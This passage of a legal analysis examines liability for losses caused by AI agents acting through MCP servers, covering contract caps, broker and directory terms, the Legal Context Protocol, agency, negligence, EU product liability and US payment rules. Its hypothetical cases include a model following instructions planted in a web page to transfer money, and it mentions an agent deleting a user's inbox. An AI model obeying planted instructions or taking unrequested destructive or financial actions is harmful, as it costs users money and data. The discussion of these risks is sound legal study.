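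### A $10,000 loss under a consumer cap

Anthropic's terms for customers of its US company exclude damages of every kind, including direct losses. They also cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Read literally, the exclusion prevents the user from recovering anything, so the cap matters only if a court upholds it but refuses to enforce the exclusion.

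Claude's Pro plan costs about $20 a month and its largest Max plan $200, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Someone who has paid for six months of Pro could therefore recover at most $120. Someone who joined last month has paid only $20, so the minimum cap of $100 applies.

OpenAI's consumer terms, as reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, cap liability at $100 or twelve months' payments. They exclude indirect losses and do not mention direct ones, but the list of exclusions ends with "or other losses", which OpenAI could argue covers direct losses too.

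The table shows how much of the loss the user would still bear after recovering the full cap. It assumes the user has already proved the host company liable and defeated any total exclusion.

| Plan | Cap | Left from a $10,000 loss | Left from an $800 loss | Left from a $199 loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, free | $100 | $9,900 | $700 | $99 |
| Claude, $20 a month for six months | $120 | $9,880 | $680 | $79 |
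| ChatGPT, $20 a month for twelve months | $240 | $9,760 | $560 | $0 |
| Claude, $200 a month for six months | $1,200 | $8,800 | $0 | $0 |

A Pro subscriber who wins on every point in the wrong-order case recovers $120, which is 1.2% of the loss. Anthropic's cap applies to all of a user's claims combined, so the subscriber can't recover another $120 for a second loss.

### Low fees and large powers

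Liability caps based on fees made more sense for software that only produced information. A $20-a-month spreadsheet program can give a wrong figure, but a person normally looks at it before sending any money. An agent on a $20 plan can send the money itself. If the user deposits another $100,000 with the broker, the possible loss grows by that amount, while the fee and the cap stay the same.

Exclusions of indirect loss cause a second problem. Roughly, a direct loss is one that follows naturally from a breach of contract, and an indirect loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances. If the user needed the Canadian dollars that evening to pay a deposit on a flat, losing the flat would probably be an indirect loss. The host company could argue that even the $10,000 is indirect, because it sold a general assistant and the trading losses came from what the user chose to connect to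 it.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses that buy AI agents, points out that technology contracts typically exclude liability for the losses that faulty agents are likely to cause. Its examples include lost profit from a mispriced product and data lost when a coding agent deletes a database. Many contracts exclude "loss of data" by name, so a user who loses files may be worse off than one who loses money.

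The companies have a reasonable argument for some kind of cap. If one subscriber in 500 lost $10,000 each month, covering those losses in full would cost $20 per subscriber, the entire fee. The host company also can't see how much money the user keeps with the broker, while the user can decide how much to put at risk. But this argument is weaker when the model misreads a plain instruction, because the user has no control over how well the model interprets instructions.

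### Where consumer law may void the clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their liability only as far as the law allows. Anthropic adds that some jurisdictions don't permit certain disclaimers, so some or all of these limits may not apply to a particular user. Users in Europe have a separate contract with Anthropic's subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland.

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly or not at all. A clause looks vulnerable if it leaves a paying customer with nothing after the service places the wrong order. A court might accept a cap of $120 more readily, but it could object to that too.

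If a court strikes out the cap, the rest of the contract normally stands and the user can claim the whole $10,000. The user still has to show that the host company broke a promise or a duty. "As is" terms contain few promises, so the claim would probably depend on statutory duties that a contract can't remove.

### The host company and the model developer

If the host company refunds the user in the wrong-order case, it may try to recover the $10,000 from the model developer. OpenAI's service terms indemnify business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, which would not cover a loss on a leveraged currency bet. OpenAI also excludes beta features from any indemnity. Under its 2025 contract for business customers, they use third-party services at their own discretion and under those services' terms, so OpenAI would have a further defense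 if the problem started at the currency server.

According to Clifford Chance, suppliers generally give narrow indemnities, and the buyer bears the risk of what the agent does. The firm advises buyers of expensive or custom-built agents to negotiate for warranties about the AI, wider indemnities, higher liability caps and access to logs. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate.

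A host company that can't recover the loss from the model developer has good reason to promise its users little. When one company is both host and developer, as Anthropic is with its Claude apps, there is no host-developer contract, but the user's contract is no more generous.

### What developers promise the directories

Anthropic runs a directory of MCP servers that Claude users can connect to. To be listed, developers must accept Anthropic's Software Directory Terms. Under the June 2026 version, developers promise that their software is lawful and that the information they supply is accurate, and they indemnify Anthropic for claims arising from their software "or users' interactions with it".

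In the false-description case, this indemnity would help the user only indirectly, if at all. If the user sued Anthropic as the host company and won $800, Anthropic could claim the money from the server operator. If Anthropic's own terms defeated the user's claim, the operator might have to pay Anthropic's legal costs, and the user would get nothing. Anthropic's consumer terms expressly let its suppliers benefit from the limits on liability, but the directory terms have no similar clause giving users the benefit of the indemnity. The indemnity is also worth little to Anthropic if the operator has closed with no money left.

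In the May 2026 version of the accompanying Software Directory Policy, Anthropic requires tool descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality" and makes annotations compulsory, although MCP leaves them optional. The dishonest currency tool described earlier breaks the first rule, so Anthropic can remove it from the directory, but the policy gives the user no refund.

The policy also excludes software that transfers money or other financial assets, or executes financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic permits it in writing. The currency server does both, so it couldn't be listed without that permission. Anthropic says it may revisit this restriction, and it can change the directory terms without notice. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the policy and the terms still apply to every listed connector, and the "verified" label on some connectors doesn't mean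 they have passed a security audit.

Users can bypass the directory by adding a server as a custom connector. The operator of an unlisted server hasn't accepted the directory terms, so Anthropic has neither the indemnity nor the promise of accurate information. The most powerful tools that users connect may therefore be subject to the fewest contractual checks.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) apply to anyone who creates a custom connector, and that may well be an ordinary user who has pasted in the address of someone else's server. The terms forbid apps to carry out money transfers or investment transactions through ChatGPT, and they make the developer indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims. OpenAI's service terms also make the user responsible for a custom app's compliance. A user who adds the currency server this way therefore seems to break the ban on financial transactions and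 to owe OpenAI an indemnity for software that someone else wrote.

### When the broker runs the server

Some brokers run their own MCP servers, so there is no separate contract between server operator and broker. An independent operator would normally have to accept the broker's API terms. Those terms could require the operator to repay the broker for bad orders, but the user wouldn't be a party to them.

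The US broker Robinhood offers an account in which customers' AI agents can trade through its MCP server. In the disclosures on the product page *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from "agent-generated decisions" and says it doesn't supervise or audit the agents. Customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can trade without the customer's confirmation if the customer has told it to.

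If the user's broker had the same terms, they would clearly cover the wrong order, since the model decided to place it. The repeated order is less clear. If the client's code automatically resends a call after a timeout, no model has decided to repeat the order, and the user could argue that the second conversion wasn't an agent-generated decision. The broker would reply that the agent's software still placed the order.

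Limiting the money the agent can reach could protect the user better than any of this wording. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the agent can trade only in the dedicated account, with the money the customer has put there. If the user had put $10,000 of the $25,000 into such an account, the second conversion would have failed for lack of funds, and the user would have kept the $199. A wrong order could still have lost the whole $10,000.

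Interactive Brokers gives agents different powers depending on how the customer connects. Its listing in the Claude directory, copied by the security company PromptArmor, describes a connector that drafts orders for the customer's approval and never submits them to the market. That fits Anthropic's ban on executing transactions. For trading without approval of each order, Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* directs customers to set up a custom connector and a separately funded "AI Partition". This option is open only to individual accounts without margin. Because these customers can't borrow from the broker to trade, the fifty-to-one currency position would probably be impossible.

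Customers also have to reconcile the broker's terms with the host company's. Interactive Brokers lists Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among the apps that can connect to its server. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users to rely on Claude's Actions "to buy or sell securities". An ordinary currency conversion seems to fall outside that ban, but a customer who had Claude buy shares might breach Anthropic's terms while using the broker's service as the broker intended.

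### Making the terms readable by agents

An assistant that chooses its own tools may encounter new terms with every server, and perhaps no one will read them. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private hearings as an alternative to court, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) to address this. It is an open standard for finding the terms of a transaction and proving later what they were. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that payment systems show what someone paid and identity systems show who acted, but neither shows which terms governed the deal.

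The basic mechanism is simple. According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, part of a draft of version 1.4, a service publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website, `/.well-known/legal-context.json`. The file needs only one field, a link to a document containing the terms. The currency server's operator could publish this fuller version:

```json
{
  "terms": "https://example.com/currency-terms.pdf",
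  "atrHash": "0x7f83b1657ff1fc53b92dc18148a1d65dfc2d4b1fa3d677284addd200126d9069",
  "acceptanceRequired": true,
  "disputeResolution": {
    "method": "Example Arbitration Rules",
    "jurisdiction": "New York, USA",
    "contact": "disputes@example.com"
  }
}
```

The `atrHash` is a digital fingerprint of the terms. Before committing the user's money, the assistant downloads the terms, calculates their fingerprint and compares it with the one quoted for the transaction. If the two match, the assistant can go ahead. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the operator later swaps the terms for a version with a lower liability cap, the new text will have a different fingerprint, so the user can prove the change.

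The draft defines four levels, and a service can choose how far to go. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* sets out what each one adds to the evidence:

| Level | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Informational | Terms at a known address | Whether the terms have changed since, and whether the user accepted them |
| 2. Provable | A fingerprint of the terms | Whether the user accepted them |
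| 3. Signed | A signature for the buyer | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4. Integrated | A named disputes procedure and links to services such as escrow | Whether a court will enforce the terms, and whether anyone can pay |

Level 1 relies on the idea, which courts developed for people, that using a service can amount to accepting its terms if they were easy enough to find. According to the appendix, no binding authority settles whether an agent's transaction at this level commits the person the agent acts for, and consumer law can override the terms at any level.

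Better proof of the terms helps whichever side the terms favour. If the operator's document caps liability at $50, a Level 3 signature gives the operator evidence that the user's agent accepted the cap. Without the signature, the user might argue that nobody had seen the clause.

Supporters of the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) don't describe its protective role consistently. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves. The American Arbitration Association writes that LCP "is not a checkpoint" and doesn't block transactions. Any halt most likely comes from the buyer's own rules, which the draft standard calls a Buyer Policy and which the agent's software would have to apply. A host company can require such approval without LCP. In its May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI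 Agents?*, the association also says that LCP doesn't solve hallucinations, model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority.

### A disputes procedure without a payer

At Level 4 of the Legal Context Protocol, the file can name the disputes procedure, the jurisdiction and a contact for complaints. It can also carry a fingerprint of the arbitration clause, so that the two sides can't argue about which version applies. Level 4 also describes an optional link through which software can file a dispute, submit a claim or check its progress. According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars (2026), the examples published with the standard include an MCP tool called `initiate_dispute`. Once somebody noticed the loss, the user's assistant could therefore start a claim for the missing $800.

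An arbitrator would then apply the terms, including any valid cap, and might order the operator to pay. LCP has no compensation fund to cover the award, and it doesn't require operators to carry insurance or show that they are solvent. A service can link to an escrow arrangement, but the draft leaves that choice to the parties and prescribes no method of enforcement. The draft also states that disputes after the event are uneconomic for small, frequent transactions, a problem that could affect a user trying to recover $199.

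Both organisations behind the Legal Context Protocol stand to gain from its success: one is an association that sells arbitration, and the other sells software for connecting agents to legal services. The sample file in an earlier draft named the association's arbitration rules as the method for resolving disputes, but the current version uses a neutral placeholder. The association plans to hand the standard to an independent foundation, probably the Linux Foundation.

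Four Pillars considers voluntary adoption the standard's biggest weakness, because services face no immediate penalty for leaving the file out. Host companies could pressure services to include it, as browser makers pressure certificate issuers. They would also have to read the terms and check the operator's finances, because a valid file can contain a promise that the operator can't or won't keep.

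## What general law says when contracts do not settle the loss

Contract terms don't cover every claim, because the user may have no contract with the company at fault, or a court may strike out a clause. Those claims fall under general law, the statutes and court-made rules that apply even between parties with no contract. In the currency example, general law determines whether the order binds the user, so that the broker can let the trade stand. It also determines whether some company must compensate the user, which may be the case even if the order is binding.

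### Does the agent's order bind the user?

The user in the wrong-order case could try to undo the leveraged trade by arguing that the order was never theirs or that it was a mistake.

US law leaves little room for the first argument. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Under Section 14 (in Texas, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 322.014*), two "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. They regarded the program as its user's tool, so an order it places counts as the user's own.

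Section 10 deals with mistakes. In the version enacted as the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, it covers changes and errors in transmissions between the parties, and has three main rules:

- If both sides agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can escape the effect of an error the procedure would have caught.
- An individual can undo their own error in dealing with the other side's program if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and have had no benefit from it.
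- In all other cases, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The second rule, which the parties can't contract out of, covers a person who mistypes an amount on a broker's website. It doesn't fit the wrong-order case, where the user typed the right thing and their own assistant got it wrong. A confirmation screen would also defeat the claim, because it gives the user a chance to correct the error.

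The first rule might help with the repeated order. Suppose the broker's terms promised to reject any order carrying a key it had already received, the host company's software sent the same key twice, and the broker's system failed to check. If a court accepted the duplicate check as a security procedure, the user could cancel the second conversion and recover the $199. Without such an agreement, the user would have to rely on the law of mistake. When only one party is mistaken, that law generally lets it out of the contract only if it didn't bear the risk of the mistake and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement would be grossly unfair. A broker that accepts leveraged orders all day has no reason to suspect this one, though two identical orders a few seconds apart look more suspicious.

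In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether a mistake could undo trades made by computer programs. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, automated orders from the trading firm B2C2 went through at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this was a breach of contract. Because programs have no knowledge of their own, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found no knowledge of a mistake that would justify undoing the trades. But those programs followed fixed rules, and both sides were businesses. A court would have trouble applying the same test to a language model, because nobody at a host company writes the rule that makes the model choose `open_position`.

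### The UN's model law and ordinary agency

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, covers AI systems whose output nobody can fully predict. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To help identify that person, the official guide lists factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. Most of these point to the user, who asked for the conversion and owns the account, although the host company controls many of the settings.

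Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the broker can't rely on an order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the broker knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. According to UNCITRAL, this covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, so the planted-instruction case could qualify. The difficulty is again whether the broker knew or should have known, and the broker's terms can exclude the article.

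The model law treats attribution separately from liability. It expressly preserves any claim the user has against the company that designed or runs the system, so a court could hold the user to the leveraged trade and still order the host company to pay for it. The European Law Institute adopted its own model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*), but those too have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

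Ordinary agency law leads to a similar result. An agent's act binds the principal, the person it acts for, if the principal authorised it, gave outsiders good reason to think so, or approved it afterwards. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't be an agent in the full legal sense. Courts will probably ask whether the company or individual that deployed it authorised its conduct, according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The user never authorised leverage but did connect a server with permission to place orders, and the broker could reasonably treat a valid order as authorised. A user who notices the position while it is in profit and decides to keep it may also have approved it.

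Agency law could help the user if the host company, rather than its software, counted as the agent. An agent who goes beyond instructions must generally compensate the principal for any resulting loss, which here would be the full $10,000. The host company would reply that it supplies a tool and has never agreed to act for anyone.

### Two American rulings on software agents

*Mobley v. Workday* gives that argument some support. Job applicants claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday directly liable alongside them. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that the court certified the case as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. Neither ruling found Workday liable. The theory also depends on discrimination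 statutes that cover an employer's agents. In addition, the applicants were outsiders, whereas the user in the currency example is the host company's own customer.

The other ruling concerned Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into users' Amazon accounts at their direction to browse and buy. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. The court found that the users' permission wasn't enough because Amazon hadn't authorised the agent's access. By June the case was before an appeals court.

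That ruling is about access and doesn't decide who bears the loss from a bad order. It shouldn't affect a user whose broker has given the server operator access to its API. It is more likely to matter when an assistant logs in to the broker's website with the user's password, since the broker could argue that the assistant had no right to access the site. PYMNTS adds that disputes over chains of agents from several companies have not yet fully reached the courts.

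### Negligence and financial loss

A user who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. California's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains. The host company is the natural defendant because it deals with the user directly and controls which tool calls go ahead.

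The last element is the hardest to satisfy in the currency example because the $10,000 is pure economic loss. Common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for such loss when it results from carelessness alone, partly because one error could expose a company to claims from an unlimited number of people. The best-known chatbot decision falls within one of their exceptions, which covers careless statements on which a customer reasonably relied.

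In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt paid full price for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because another page on its site ruled out applications after travel.

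*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove, and did prove, that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that a loss followed. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

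The *Moffatt* decision carries limited weight. The tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a superficial analysis. The facts were also unusually simple. One company owned the website, the chatbot and the fare rules, so nobody could blame a supplier. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, and a host company is unlikely to repeat that error. The chatbot also only supplied information, and a person then acted on it.

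That last difference matters most in the false-description case. The model read the server operator's false description, but the user may never have seen it, so the user would have to argue that the assistant's reliance counts as their own. That argument has some logic, because a law that treats the assistant's orders as the user's could treat its reliance the same way. But the user has better claims. The operator took the $800 on purpose, which is both fraud and conversion, the wrongful taking of someone else's property.

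### Carelessness in a system that fails now and then

Every language model misreads some instructions, so a single wrong order doesn't prove that anyone was careless. The user has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. American courts sometimes use a test from Judge Learned Hand, who compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

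Suppose the model turns one conversion in 10,000 into a leveraged bet that loses $10,000. The expected loss is $1 per conversion. A confirmation prompt that takes ten cents' worth of the user's time and catches half of these errors prevents 50 cents of that loss, so leaving it out looks careless. If the error rate is one in a million, the same prompt prevents only half a cent of expected loss but still takes ten cents' worth of time. A court might then find that the host company had acted reasonably, and the user whose conversion went wrong would bear the whole $10,000. That user's best argument is that the host company could have asked for confirmation only before leveraged trades, which would have cost almost nothing.

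The user needs the host company's records to make this argument, because the company holds the test results needed to calculate the error rate. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also warns that conduct that counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become established, according to PYMNTS.

### Dividing the cause among five parties

Several companies could have prevented the loss in the planted-instruction case. The model developer trained a model that followed instructions in a stranger's text. The host company let the model make a transfer after it had read an outside web page, the server operator set no limits on who could receive money, and the broker paid an unfamiliar account. The user had given the server permission to make transfers.

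The law accepts that a loss can have several causes, so the user doesn't have to identify a single one. The outsider's crime doesn't automatically excuse the other parties, because a careful company would foresee prompt injection. But the user must show that each defendant's carelessness probably made a difference. If the missing safeguard would have stopped 60% of such attacks, it would probably have stopped this one and the claim can succeed in full, but if it would have stopped only 40%, the usual rule gives the user nothing from that defendant.

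When a court finds several parties at fault, it divides the responsibility among them. Suppose the loss is $10,000, the outsider cannot be made to pay, and the court assigns 50% to the outsider, 30% to the host company, 10% to the model developer and 10% to the user. If each defendant owes only its own share, the user can collect $3,000 from the host company and $1,000 from the developer, but cannot recover the outsider's $5,000. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect $9,000 from the host company alone and leave it to pursue the others. Jurisdictions differ on which rule applies, and some mix the two.

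### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The section changes less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the argument it bars, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude legitimate evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators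 amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained.

In the wrong-order case, the host company could no longer argue that the model decided by itself to open the position, but it could still argue that the model developer was at fault or that the user had approved the order, which are the arguments that make these cases expensive.

The word "used" can also deprive the user of a defense. If the market moved 3% against the $500,000 position before the broker closed it, the loss would be $15,000, or $5,000 more than the stake. If the broker sued for that $5,000 and a court applied the section to the claim, the user couldn't argue that the assistant had acted alone.

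### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. Plaintiffs in the US, including Florida's attorney general in a suit against OpenAI, have begun to bring such claims over AI. But US courts generally don't allow them for purely financial losses.

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules with software in mind. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An assistant launched in 2025 could come under the new rules if it is substantially modified after that date, including by a software update,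 because the modified version counts as a new product.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe, so telling users to check the assistant's work wouldn't be enough to make a defective assistant compliant with that standard.

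**Connected servers.** A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it integrated or agreed to have integrated. It doesn't agree merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. A host company whose assistant supports MCP is therefore probably not liable for defects in a server that the user added by pasting in its address, but it probably is liable for defects in a server that it presents as part of the assistant. The directive's preamble gives the example of a television marketed as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's site. If the app is defective, the television's maker and the app's maker are both liable. A server listed in a host company's directory falls somewhere between one the user pasted in and one presented as part of the assistant.

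**Open-source code.** The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption covers a hobbyist's free MCP server, but not one whose operator charges for it or collects personal data for purposes such as advertising. If a company builds a hobbyist's code into its own product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that code.

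The directive compensates death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant doesn't use professionally. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". The directive therefore doesn't cover the money lost in any of the four versions of the currency example. The broker's records accurately show a trade that took place, which counts against any argument that the wrong order corrupted the user's account balance data.

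If a defective server wipes a folder of family photographs and a recovery firm charges $900 to restore them, the user can claim the $900 under the directive. If a free backup exists, there is no financial loss to claim. A freelancer who loses client files gets nothing under the directive, even if the files also had a private use.

The directive covers all material losses that result from the destroyed data, which could produce odd results. If the assistant deleted the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding $10,000, the owner could argue that the deletion caused the loss of the $10,000, but the directive would not cover the same sum lost on a wrong order.

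For losses it does cover, the directive removes many of the obstacles described above. A claimant with a plausible case can get a court order for the defendant's evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions. They are jointly and severally liable, and they can't limit their liability by contract or reduce it because a hacker contributed to the loss. A claimant's own carelessness may reduce the award.

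A European user who has lost $10,000 has to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place. Some countries, such as France, are more willing than common-law countries to compensate purely financial loss. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation and includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

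### A bill in the US Congress

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a congressional proposal announced in October, would go further than California's statute. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

However, the user in the currency example may not be a third party. Someone who subscribes to Claude has a contract with the developer, and a court could read "third parties" as people outside that relationship. A customer of an independent host company would have a better argument for being a third party, so who qualifies depends largely on how the bill defines the term.

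### Is there a gap in the law?

Li, an actuary at the insurance company Amerisure, writes that AI agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners, a principle he says "is not in serious dispute." He cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for. Li considers the unsettled question to be how insurers should price the risk. UNCITRAL similarly assumed that existing law can deal with unexpected outputs, and made article 8 optional partly for that reason. On this view, new rules for AI could disrupt contract and negligence principles that already work.

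Those on the other side focus on what customers actually recover. Clifford Chance warns of a liability gap in which a business may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly. Consumers face the further problem that their claims are small. Suppose a user pays $125 to file a claim for the $199, gets the fee back only by winning, and has a 60% chance of winning. The claim is worth about $69 on average, before counting the user's time. An hour with a software expert would probably cost at least that much.

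*Moffatt* is a fair reply to the point about small claims, because Moffatt won about C$650 without a lawyer and recovered the C$125 fee. But the case took until February 2024, about fifteen months after the flights, and it had only one defendant and a screenshot that proved the main fact. Li acknowledges that the evidence can be thin. When the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

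The two sides are partly answering different questions. Existing law ensures that an AI system is never the only party responsible. But "the owner" of an agent is often the user, so this principle can leave the user bearing the loss. To recover a financial loss, the user then needs a second claim against a company, and that claim has to overcome the rules on pure economic loss, the division of causes and the cost of suing. The critics are right about most consumer losses of this kind, though their argument is weaker where a thief can be identified or a European user has lost personal data.

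The table applies the three routes to the four cases, leaving aside contractual caps and payment refund rules.

| Case | Does the order bind the user? | Negligence or a similar claim | EU product liability | Likely defendant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong order, $10,000 | Probably, unless the broker had reason to know of the mistake | Possible, for allowing leverage without asking, but the loss is purely economic | No | The host company, perhaps with the model developer |
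| False description, $800 | The conversion does, but the user never ordered the $800 transfer | Strong, for fraud or conversion | No | The server operator |
| Planted instruction, $10,000 | Possibly, if the broker had no reason to suspect the transfer | Possible, for failing to guard against a known attack, with the cause divided among several parties | No | The host company, since the outsider is out of reach |
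| Repeated order, $199 | Probably, unless the broker skipped an agreed duplicate check or should have noticed | Possible, for resending the order or failing to catch the duplicate, but rarely worth pursuing | No | The host company or the server operator |

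## Refund rights under different payment methods

A user who cannot recover a loss through contracts or legal claims may still be able to get a refund under the rules for the payment method. The user complains to a bank or card company instead of suing, and often gets an answer within weeks. The rules differ by payment method, so the same tool call can result in a full refund or none.

An ordinary purchase shows the differences between payment methods better than the currency example, where the largest loss can come from a trade inside a brokerage account. Suppose a shop offers a `buy_item` tool through its MCP server. A user asks for a laptop with 32 GB of memory for under $600, and the assistant orders one with 16 GB for $500. The shop describes the laptop correctly, delivers it on time and doesn't accept returns. The assistant might have paid by credit card, by bank transfer, or in stablecoins,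 which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep each worth a dollar.

### Theft and the wrong laptop

If a thief had copied the card number and bought the laptop, the payment would be unauthorised, which gives consumers strong rights against their banks. But this user allowed the assistant to pay, and it bought the wrong thing. Someone who sends a friend to buy a laptop and gets the wrong one would normally complain to the friend, not the bank.

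Agents make it harder to tell authorised payments from unauthorised ones. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every instruction but leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that the agent only had authority to buy a usable ticket. The bank is badly placed to judge because it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

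### Bank transfers under Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

The bank refunds an unauthorised transfer and bears the loss unless it can recover the money elsewhere. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback software to merchants, sets out what the consumer may still have to pay. A consumer whose card or code is stolen owes at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days, and up to $500 if they report it later. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement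 that shows it, they can face unlimited liability for later unauthorised transfers.

The definition of an unauthorized transfer leaves out transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of access. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the agreed limits, unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer use the card.

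An assistant that buys the wrong laptop closely resembles the co-worker. Arguing that the exclusion covers a "person", and that software isn't one, does little to help the consumer, because an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the consumer. If the assistant is only a tool, the consumer made the payment. If the host company made it, the company counts as a person to whom the consumer gave access.

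A better argument is that the credential may not be an access device. The CFPB defines an access device as something "that may be used by the consumer" to start a transfer, and Visa plans to issue tokens that work for only one agent. If the consumer can't use such a token, it may fall outside the definition, and the exclusion wouldn't apply. The claim would then depend on whether the assistant had actual authority to buy a 16-gigabyte laptop, and it did not. The user would still have to show that they received no benefit, most simply by not keeping the laptop.

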